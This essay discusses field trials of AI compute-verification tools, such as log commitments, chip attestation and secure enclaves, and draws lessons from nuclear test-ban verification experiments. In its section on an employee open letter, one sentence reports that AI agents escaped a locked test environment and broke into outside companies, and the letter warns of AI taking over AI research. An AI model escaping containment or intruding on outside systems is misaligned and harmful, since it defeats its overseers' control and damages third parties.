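# Testing AI compute-monitoring and audit tools with developers before an international agreement

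## What is tested, and why before an agreement

A field trial of AI verification tests a tool that could later show whether a state or a company is keeping to limits on AI development. The trial takes place on working equipment or inside a working organisation. The tools include devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, software that lets an outsider test a model without seeing it, and arrangements for outside assessors to work inside an AI company. No international agreement requires any of them yet. Most of the AI trials date from 2025 and 2026, and they are small.

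In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They call the party that tries to show its compliance the prover, and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. Two rival states that signed an agreement would each play both roles.

### Why rivals need to check each other

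A state that limits its own AI work while a rival continues may fall behind and gain little safety. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect states to hold back from limits for this reason unless they can check that others comply. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has reason to defect.

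An invented example shows how inspection can change the incentive to cheat. Suppose two states each score 3 a year if both hold back and 1 a year if both race, while a state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing scores more whatever the other side does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and each gets 1. Now suppose inspection exposes a cheating state after *d* years of a *T*-year agreement, and the other side then starts racing too. The cheating state scores 4*d* + (*T* − *d*) in total, but would have scored 3*T* by complying, so cheating scores more only if *d* is more than two thirds of *T*. In a nine-year agreement, that means more than six years of undetected cheating. In practice, a few months of secret training might give a lasting lead. The cheating state's score would then stay above 1 after discovery, and only fast detection would deter cheating.

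Companies face the same problem as governments. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think no AI company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would take its place. According to this account, the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement to confirm that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

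### Why compute is the thing to check

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with access can copy the data and algorithms, but compute consists of machines in buildings that draw a great deal of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to focus on compute. It is necessary, and the amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large clusters are hard to hide, and excludable, because chips, unlike ideas, can be withheld by a supplier. It is quantifiable in operations per second, memory or number of linked devices. Finally, few firms supply it, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

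The same brief lists weaknesses. Chips can go missing before they reach a monitored site, a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the scheme, and a monitoring device may itself contain a backdoor. Harack and colleagues plan for two more: that developers will learn to train large models across many small, scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will get much more capability from the same number of chips. Either development would weaken any rule that covers only large sites. The case for monitoring compute rests on the fact that it is still the easiest of the three inputs to control.

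Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing, since the same accelerators can train a model or run a finished one. Baker and colleagues therefore say a verifier must confirm both that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the prover says they are and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A trial on a cluster whose owner has given testers access can examine the checks on declared work, and perhaps whether that work accounts for the site's total capacity, but it can't show how well anyone would find a secret data centre. For that, Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement.

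### One claim, followed through

The operator of a data centre in State A might tell State B that the site runs only inference. This is a claim in the technical sense, a statement that evidence can confirm or refute. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post about the work of two firms that build verification tools, gives it as the first example. An agreement might depend on such a claim if it let companies keep serving existing models but not train new ones. One night of training on one row of racks would refute the claim. Confirming it is much harder, because State B has to account for all the chips all the time.

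The operator keeps logs of what each machine did, and State B worries that the operator will alter them before an inspection. A commitment makes such changes detectable. Every hour the operator puts the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives State B the string, which reveals almost nothing about the log. If State B later asks for the log from three o'clock on Tuesday morning, the operator has to produce a file that yields the same string, and changing a single character would yield a different one. A commitment can't show whether the log was true when the operator wrote it, so State B also needs evidence that the operator did not write, such as a reading from a device on the network cables.

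Another tool is attestation, in which an accelerator signs a statement about its identity, its firmware or the software loaded on it. State B can compare the statement with a list of the chips that should be on the site. How far State B can rely on the signature depends on how well the chip protects its signing key and how much State B trusts the manufacturer. Such trust is difficult between rival states, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that several parties jointly audit the hardware and software before anyone relies on them.

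State B now wants to run a checking program over the logs. The operator doesn't want foreign officials reading its trade secrets, and State B may not want the operator to read the program, because the operator could then prepare for the test. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that can take in the logs and the program, run the check and release only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that recent Nvidia chips already offer a commercial version, called confidential computing. He thinks it is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China. For secrets that might draw such an attempt, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The operator would bring its original data there, the earlier commitments would expose any substitution, and the check would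 run on machines that neither side controls alone.

### Why the testing cannot wait

Every step in that example has a weak point, and nobody knows how serious the weak points are until people try to exploit them. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect evaders to get around both the chip-based and the external devices until research has advanced substantially. They say pilot programmes and red teaming would help advance it, and that such work determines whether states that come to consider verification will find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

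Estimates of how long it would take to develop verification tools vary widely. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think hardware-based verification could be produced at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. This disagreement is a reason to build the tools and test them.

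*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December 2026 overview by a writer who disclaims expertise, says that the technical tools are still not ready to deploy. Without them, a treaty to pause training would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites until working tools allowed the data centres to be switched back on.

### Five kinds of trial

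Trials differ in how much of the real situation they include. The table runs from the least realistic to the most.

| Kind of trial | What the tool meets there | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bench prototype | Real accelerators, on a rack that the builders control | Amodo's pilot of network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s |
| Equipment hosted in a working cluster | Other people's workloads, staff and uptime requirements | Lucid Computing's racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster |
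| Hosted equipment under independent attack | People whose job is to defeat it | The same Lucid testbed, which has a government-funded red team |
| Trial inside a frontier developer | Trade secrets and production systems | Audit trials only: the OpenMined demonstration with Anthropic, and embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Joint trial by rival states | An adversary who wants to examine the tool as well as use it | None of the trials above; the nuclear precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment |

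The descriptions of the Amodo and Lucid projects come from their builders, in a post that reports no results from either. The post says a hardware engineering firm is "creating" a pilot on one rack, which suggests that Amodo's system is at the bench stage. It also says Lucid's red team has authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

There is no known public account of a frontier developer hosting compute-monitoring equipment on its production clusters. Amodo's post names no such host, though one might expect it to. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, since a company could run a trial confidentially.

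Frontier developers have taken part in trials of a different sort. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Anthropic, in which the parties jointly inspected a piece of code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He gives no figures for the demonstration's size. He says the approach could work at scale today, but this is a forecast about software that these partners have tried once. In December 2026 the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. Both arrangements let outsiders learn about models and company practice, but State B could not use either to find out whether a given row of racks had been training overnight.

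### Who takes part

Small hardware firms build the tools, and research institutes do much of the design work. RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led two of the most complete studies. Governments fund attack teams, and the British government is a partner in a demonstration. Chip makers matter even when they don't take part in a trial, because the security features in their products limit what attestation and enclaves can do.

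AI companies have been involved from early on, mostly through their researchers. Amodo dates the field from a paper that came out in 2020, a month before OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The paper's contributors came from OpenAI, Google Research, universities and think tanks. Some tools serve many rules and others only one, and Amodo's post now asks companies and governments to indicate which claims matter most to them.

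### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The companies' interest became much more visible on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI developers published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter concerns a broader danger, that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up until no one can understand or control the results. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. It asks only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for doing so.

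One copy of the letter has 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

Some coverage overstated the request. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) wrote for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow development. In the text, the staff asked only for the means to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

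OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter as companies. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute, alongside other developers, to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow" the frontier. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, counts both statements as endorsements. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not replied when Gold's report appeared, so their senior staff's signatures are personal.

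For field trials, the letter is useful mainly as a statement of demand. It does not name a particular tool, mention compute or inspection, or commit any signatory's employer to giving access to a computing cluster. The signatories also disagree about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes personal comments from the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned response is better than a panicked one. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are also unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Even so, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with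 colleagues, recommends speeding up the development of verification technology now.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, came closest to proposing trials with developers. He wrote in his comment that he would like the companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government becomes involved.

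## What trials did for nuclear arms control

Governments and private scientists tested ways of checking compliance with nuclear arms limits several times before any treaty required them. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025), writing about international cooperation on AI, credit the best known of these trials, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, with helping progress on arms control agreements. A treaty entered into force two years after that experiment. Other trials produced instruments that no treaty has used, and one series led to a worldwide monitoring network for a treaty that is still not in force.

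| Trial | What it tested | Where | What happened to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT seismic data exchanges, from 1984 | Whether many countries could pool recordings quickly | Stations in dozens of countries | Treaty signed in 1996, not in force |
| Private seismic stations, from 1986 | Whether stations near a test site could police a ban on all but small explosions | Kazakhstan, with matching stations planned around the Nevada site | No test ban at the time; more stations followed |
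| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Two ways of measuring the size of an explosion | Nevada and Semipalatinsk | Threshold Test Ban Treaty in force from December 1990 |
| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | Radiation detectors for finding a warhead on a ship | A Soviet cruiser | No treaty adopted such inspections |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002 | Confirming that a container holds weapon plutonium without revealing the design | American and Russian laboratories | Neither government put the system to use |
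| UK–Norway exercises, from 2007 | Following a warhead through dismantlement | Norway and the United Kingdom | No dismantlement treaty |

### The unratified treaty

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured as the equivalent weight of TNT, and 150 kilotons is roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the treaty, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet weapons agencies first wanted annual quotas by yield, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. His delegation set the idea aside, partly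 because such an intricate scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

Accounts conflict on how the two leaders reached 150 kilotons. Timerbaev's diary relays a story from a former deputy to Henry Kissinger, in which the US military asked for 600 kilotons and Kissinger brought the figure down. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon proposed 100 kilotons and his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Both accounts describe bargaining over weapons programmes, and neither suggests that anyone chose the number because instruments could measure it especially well.

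The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other data on the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area. Seismologists needed these data to calibrate their yield estimates. But the exchange was due only at ratification, and several US senators were unwilling to ratify because they doubted the estimates. President Carter, meanwhile, set the treaty aside because he wanted a ban on all tests. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988, although both said they had observed the limit since 1976. An agreement can stall when the evidence that would reassure doubters becomes available only after they have agreed, and a trial is one way to provide that evidence earlier.

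### Estimating a yield from far away

A seismologist who wants the yield of a distant explosion usually starts with the P wave, a compression wave that reaches the recording station first. Its magnitude is log(*A*/*T*) + *C*, where *A* is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, *T* is the duration of one cycle of the wave and *C* corrects for distance. The seismologist averages the magnitudes from several stations and then works out the yield *q* from a second formula:

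magnitude = *a* + *b* log *q* + correction for the test site

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield. American analysts had derived their values from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion there produces a larger signal than an equal one in Nevada. A US test under an Alaskan island had shown the size of this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

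When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. A year later, the centre's scientific reviewers conceded that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Suppose, for example, that the local rock makes every explosion look twice as large as it would in Nevada, so that a legal test of 140 kilotons looks like 280. The full correction brings the estimate back to 140. Half the correction, applied to the magnitude, brings it only to about 198, which still looks like a violation. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated charges, from 1981 until 1990, of "likely" Soviet violations.

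Even after a correction, yield estimates had a random error that officials put at a factor of two. This means that if the true yield is 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That was possible but very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below. A government that planned to cheat could not control the error, and its 300-kiloton test would be about as likely to register above 600.

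Seismologists could also have reduced the random error by combining methods. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is e raised to the power (ln *K*)/√*Z*. Two methods that each have a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Waves that travel along the surface or through the crust could supply the second and third estimates, but they are weaker than P waves and more useful to stations inside the testing country.

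### The cable beside the bomb

President Reagan wanted yields measured at the test site, and his government proposed a method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). The inspecting team lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how fast it shortens over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so an analyst can estimate the yield by fitting the readings to a formula from earlier US tests. The foreign team has to work beside the weapon, and Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, describes such methods as more intrusive than seismic ones.

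In August 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet test sites. It based the prediction on four trials in Nevada and restricted it to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock that American testers knew. Officials often left out the condition about rock when they compared the method with seismology in public.

CORRTEX needed calibration too. At a depth of 700 metres, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable shifts a reading near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which readings analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, readings from a 4.5-millisecond window gave yields between 45 and 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower window gave an average of 60, but the analysts needed experience of similar tests to know which window to use.

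The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, concluded that CORRTEX, the on-site method, would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for it. Later data gave the study limited support. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past explosions, and a station in Norway had recorded the crustal waves from four of them. All four seismic yield estimates fell within the 30 per cent error that the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

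### Two explosions in 1988

The two governments agreed at the Washington summit in December 1987 to try both methods on the same explosions, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed terms in Moscow the following May. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment was the first time scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had worked together.

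Each country hosted the other once. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that 34 American technicians were at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan by June. Soviet scientists were preparing in Nevada at the same time. In July the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, the site's manager said the explosion's only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors.

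The White House already wanted the experiment to support CORRTEX. In a statement on 17 August, the day of the Nevada explosion, it called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept the method (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiment was therefore partly a comparison and partly an effort to persuade the Soviet Union.

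The Nevada readings embarrassed the method's sponsors. Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a seismic reading of 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield, and announced that the American instrument had shown the United States violating the treaty. If the true yield was 140, CORRTEX read 11 to 16 per cent too high, well inside its stated error. Any instrument with a known error will sometimes indicate a breach when a party has complied. The treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, and the State Department said the test complied with the limit, although the US government had for years treated similar excesses in its estimates of Soviet tests as probable violations.

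The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House announced the same day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), though it could hardly have had time for a full comparison. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) later combined two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine say that the US government refused to release the official yield, along with those of five earlier Soviet tests, even though Moscow had given permission. Those six yields would have more than doubled the public evidence on how the methods compared.

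### The 1990 protocol

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The protocols allowed both CORRTEX measurements and seismic stations inside the testing country. The right to inspect began at a planned yield of 35 kilotons, and the right to measure at 50. The trial had helped to make CORRTEX, the American method, acceptable alongside seismic monitoring.

The Senate Intelligence Committee then assessed whether the arrangements would work, and its chairman reported that they were sufficient (Boren, 1990, *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*). The Soviet Union could still exceed the limit slightly without the United States being certain of it, but a large violation would be much harder to hide. To disguise a 300-kiloton test, for example, the Soviet Union could explode the device in a huge underground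 cavity to muffle the signal, but digging one in secret would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee also ruled out any major past Soviet violation.

It was less satisfied with American preparations for receiving inspectors. Two years after Soviet scientists had worked in Nevada, US agencies had not completed a joint assessment of the risk that Soviet officials would use their visits to gather intelligence. The protocol allowed the United States to escort visitors, examine their equipment and fit devices that limited what the equipment could pick up. Hosting one carefully prepared experiment had evidently not settled how to host routine inspections.

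The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October. Neither it nor Russia has tested since, so American inspectors never used the protocol on a Soviet explosion, even though its measurement tool had taken up much of the negotiations.

### Did CORRTEX postpone a full test ban?

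Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a total test ban drew attention away from the method that a ban would need by treating CORRTEX as the standard and seismology as inadequate. CORRTEX works only if the tester announces the explosion and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it is useless against secret tests, which are the main worry under a total ban. Remote seismology works for both announced and secret tests.

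Van der Vink and Paine's best evidence concerns data that the US government declined to collect. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the White House rejected the plan. In June 1988 the administration told Congress that such stations "would serve no practical purpose" for comparison with CORRTEX, and in the same reply complained that the data on seismic accuracy were inadequate. Van der Vink and Paine also quote Frank Gaffney, a test ban opponent who had recently left a senior Pentagon post. Gaffney wrote that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because spending time on monitoring methods irrelevant to a full ban made it easier to resist one.

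Both authors had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that runs seismic stations, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned against testing. But Gaffney's account is hard to dismiss because he had no reason to help their case.

The reply in the Senate committee's report is that the US government could not tell whether slight violations had taken place, and that this was reason enough to negotiate stricter protocols. The administration could add that it had never hidden its aim, since the White House said on the day of the Nevada explosion that the United States must continue testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The administration delivered the better checks on a testing threshold that it had promised.

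The committee's point justifies better measurement, but not a preference for CORRTEX over calibrated seismic stations, and some of the uncertainty came from the US government's own choice of correction. Still, a full ban would probably not have arrived much sooner without CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine themselves say that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several administrations to stop testing. When political support changed, the new treaty did not prevent further limits on testing. Congress imposed a moratorium on US tests in September 1992, less than two years after ratification. The technical dispute seems to have been useful to people who had already decided against a ban, and a different instrument would not have changed their minds.

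### The private seismic stations

A private project collected some of the data that Washington had declined to collect. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations within 125 miles of the Semipalatinsk test site, with three more to follow around the Nevada site. Thomas Cochran, the council's senior scientist, told Spencer (1995) in the interview *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995* that he had proposed the project to show that stations inside a country could verify a ban on all but small explosions. The US government had no part in the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*.

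*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, describes how researchers from three American universities set up the first seismic station on 9 July 1986. Soviet scientists helped to run the stations. The Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so for the first seven months the stations had no nuclear explosion nearby to record. In September 1987 the joint team fired three large chemical explosions to measure how well the ground carried high-frequency waves and how sensitive the instruments were. These experiments could show how small an explosion the stations would detect, but they could not calibrate the yields of large nuclear tests.

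The most important result was that the Soviet Union allowed the stations at all. During talks on a full ban in 1979, the United States had proposed an American station at the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted within months, but by then the United States had restricted exports of the equipment because of the invasion of Afghanistan. The 1986 project clearly showed that foreign instruments could operate near a secret site. Van der Vink and Paine say that IRIS saw the opportunity and negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy. A joint programme that also included the US Geological Survey began in April 1988. By 1993 it had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union and seven more being installed.

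The Soviet authorities had approved the project to convince sceptics that a test ban was verifiable, but no ban followed directly. A private group could build instruments and obtain the host government's consent, but it could not make the other government want the treaty.

### A warhead at sea

Cochran and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov later led a second private project, which Hughes mentions in introducing an interview with Cochran. This dispute was over nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny which ships carried them, and American negotiators said no one could verify a limit. In July 1989 the Soviet Navy let the project's visitors board the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. One of the ship's launch tubes held a missile with a live warhead.

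The American team placed a gamma-ray detector on the tube. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, and the detector picked up both metals through the tube wall. A Soviet team flew a neutron detector past the ship in a helicopter and also found the warhead. These tests involved only one warhead on one ship, so they did not show how the detectors would perform against shielding or a crew trying to hide something.

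The superpowers never adopted the method for ships, and the limit it was built for went ahead without it. Under the START treaty of 1991 they exchanged declarations about their nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, with no inspections to check them. Later that year both presidents announced that they would remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships, again without verification.

### A working network without a treaty in force

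A longer series of trials prepared for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The practical difficulty was combining recordings from many countries fast enough to locate a suspicious event. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which organised the Group of Scientific Experts Technical Tests (GSETT), in which participating countries used their own stations. In the first test, in 1984, they mainly exchanged short summaries of recorded signals. In the second, in 1991, they sent the recordings themselves. The third began in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, and many stations sent data continuously to a prototype data centre near Washington.

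The negotiators adopted much of that design for the International Monitoring System, which makes GSETT the clearest case of a trial whose methods a treaty took over. The system now combines seismic stations with sensors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. It has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

The treaty is still not in force. It takes effect only 180 days after every state on a fixed list has ratified it, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains. The list has 44 states. The encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* counts nine that have not ratified: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* gives eight, probably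 because its count does not reflect Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023.

Joint preparation continued after the signing. In October 1998 American and Russian specialists spent six days at Snezhinsk, a Russian weapons laboratory town, working through imaginary on-site inspections on paper. One aim was to find ambiguities in the treaty text, according to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*. A year later the US Senate rejected the treaty. The Arms Control Association reports that the hearings had focused on whether the United States could detect cheating and whether it could keep its weapons reliable without tests.

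In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that more than 20 years of technical progress have refuted both objections. The Senate has still not approved the treaty, even though the monitoring network has improved, which suggests that doubts about detection were not the main obstacle. In 2018 the Trump administration opposed ratification but promised to keep supporting the monitoring system, which shows that a state can find a verification tool useful and still reject the agreement it was meant to serve.

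### Tools for secrets that nobody could show

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had plutonium from weapons they no longer needed. They considered letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirm that the plutonium stayed out of weapons, but its shape and mass were secret. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, the two governments and the agency worked on an information barrier. This is a sealed system that measures the contents of a container and shows only yes-or-no answers to agreed questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons grade, and whether its mass exceeds a set amount.

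The host fears that such a box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. Both therefore need to examine the equipment before anyone relies on it. The secure enclave in the example of State A and State B poses the same difficulty. The parties demonstrated prototypes in their laboratories, drafted a model legal agreement, and declared the work complete in 2002. Neither government then used the system to put classified weapon material under IAEA inspection. There was no treaty under which to use it, and both governments had lost interest.

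In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the weapon state from sharing design information, so Norwegian inspectors could not examine a warhead directly. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the weapon state, British specialists played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, examined how a host controls inspectors' access to a sensitive building. The partners also built information barriers together. The exercises gave both sides practice with seals, escorts and restricted access, but they involved two friendly governments and no real warhead, so they were an easier test than inspecting a rival state with something to hide.

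### Why the order of events is weak evidence

Accounts of the 1988 experiment often credit it with bringing about the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that the experiments' success "led to the ratification". Some evidence besides the timing supports this. The United States had made its preferred method a condition for ratification, the experiment let Soviet specialists see that method used, and the protocol then included it.

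But improving relations may have produced both the experiment and the treaty. The James Martin Center attributes the experiment to the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in November 1990 that his government now mainly wanted to avoid offending Washington in the testing talks, because it sought agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. If so, Moscow might have accepted CORRTEX without seeing it. In a 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful uses such as digging canals, the superpowers had already agreed to allow foreign observers at some large explosions, although that treaty also remained unratified until 1990.

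The limit had also become easier to accept. Both countries were free to test large warheads until 1976, and better missile accuracy later made high yields less important. The treaty required little sacrifice in 1990, so winning support for it took less persuasion than a ban on all testing would have.

Trials followed by a treaty are easier to remember than those that were not, so it is useful to check the others too. Of the six trials in the table, only the Joint Verification Experiment preceded a treaty that both adopted its tools and entered into force. Six cases are too few for a success rate, and adding the trial inspections that governments held at chemical and biological plants would not make them a controlled comparison. The six cases do show that a working tool is not enough for arms control, and the Black Sea case suggests that one isn't always necessary.

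Participants tend to value the 1988 experiment for bringing the two sides together rather than for its measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said he was certain that the main result was the chance for personal contact with American nuclear physicists. His colleague Evgeny Avrorin remembered an American saying that he could no longer imagine how the two countries could start a war. These recollections come from people who were proud of their work, and trust between scientists is not the same as trust between governments. Nick Aquilina, who managed the Nevada site, had a more practical view. In *Interview with Nick Aquilina* (Leavitt, 2004), he recalls that diplomats often proposed or insisted on measures that were not feasible for the people running a test site. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation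 in considering how China and the United States could develop verification methods that both would trust.

The personal contacts did have consequences after the Soviet Union collapsed. Mikhailov became Russia's first minister of atomic energy, and Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* credits him with protecting his scientists' cooperation with the Americans when both countries feared for the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons and materials. In 1996 he was one of the three officials who launched the Trilateral Initiative, but his good relations with the Americans did not get its equipment into use.

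## Choosing the claim and the pass mark

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so the people testing ways to verify it had a definite number to check. AI has no agreed limit yet, so the people planning a trial have to start from an aim, such as "nobody trains a more dangerous model this year", and turn it into a testable claim. They also have to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be. The White House declared the 1988 experiment a success on the day of the second explosion, and a pass mark written down beforehand makes it harder to issue a verdict that way.

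### From an aim to a claim

A testable claim names the machines, the period and the activity, as in "the 100,000 accelerators at this site ran only inference in June". A claim this specific usually leaves out part of what concerned the negotiators. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could establish that a model's training stayed below a set number of operations and still not know whether that limit prevents the harm the negotiators were worried about. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) covers only whether an operator ran undeclared work, not which work to allow.

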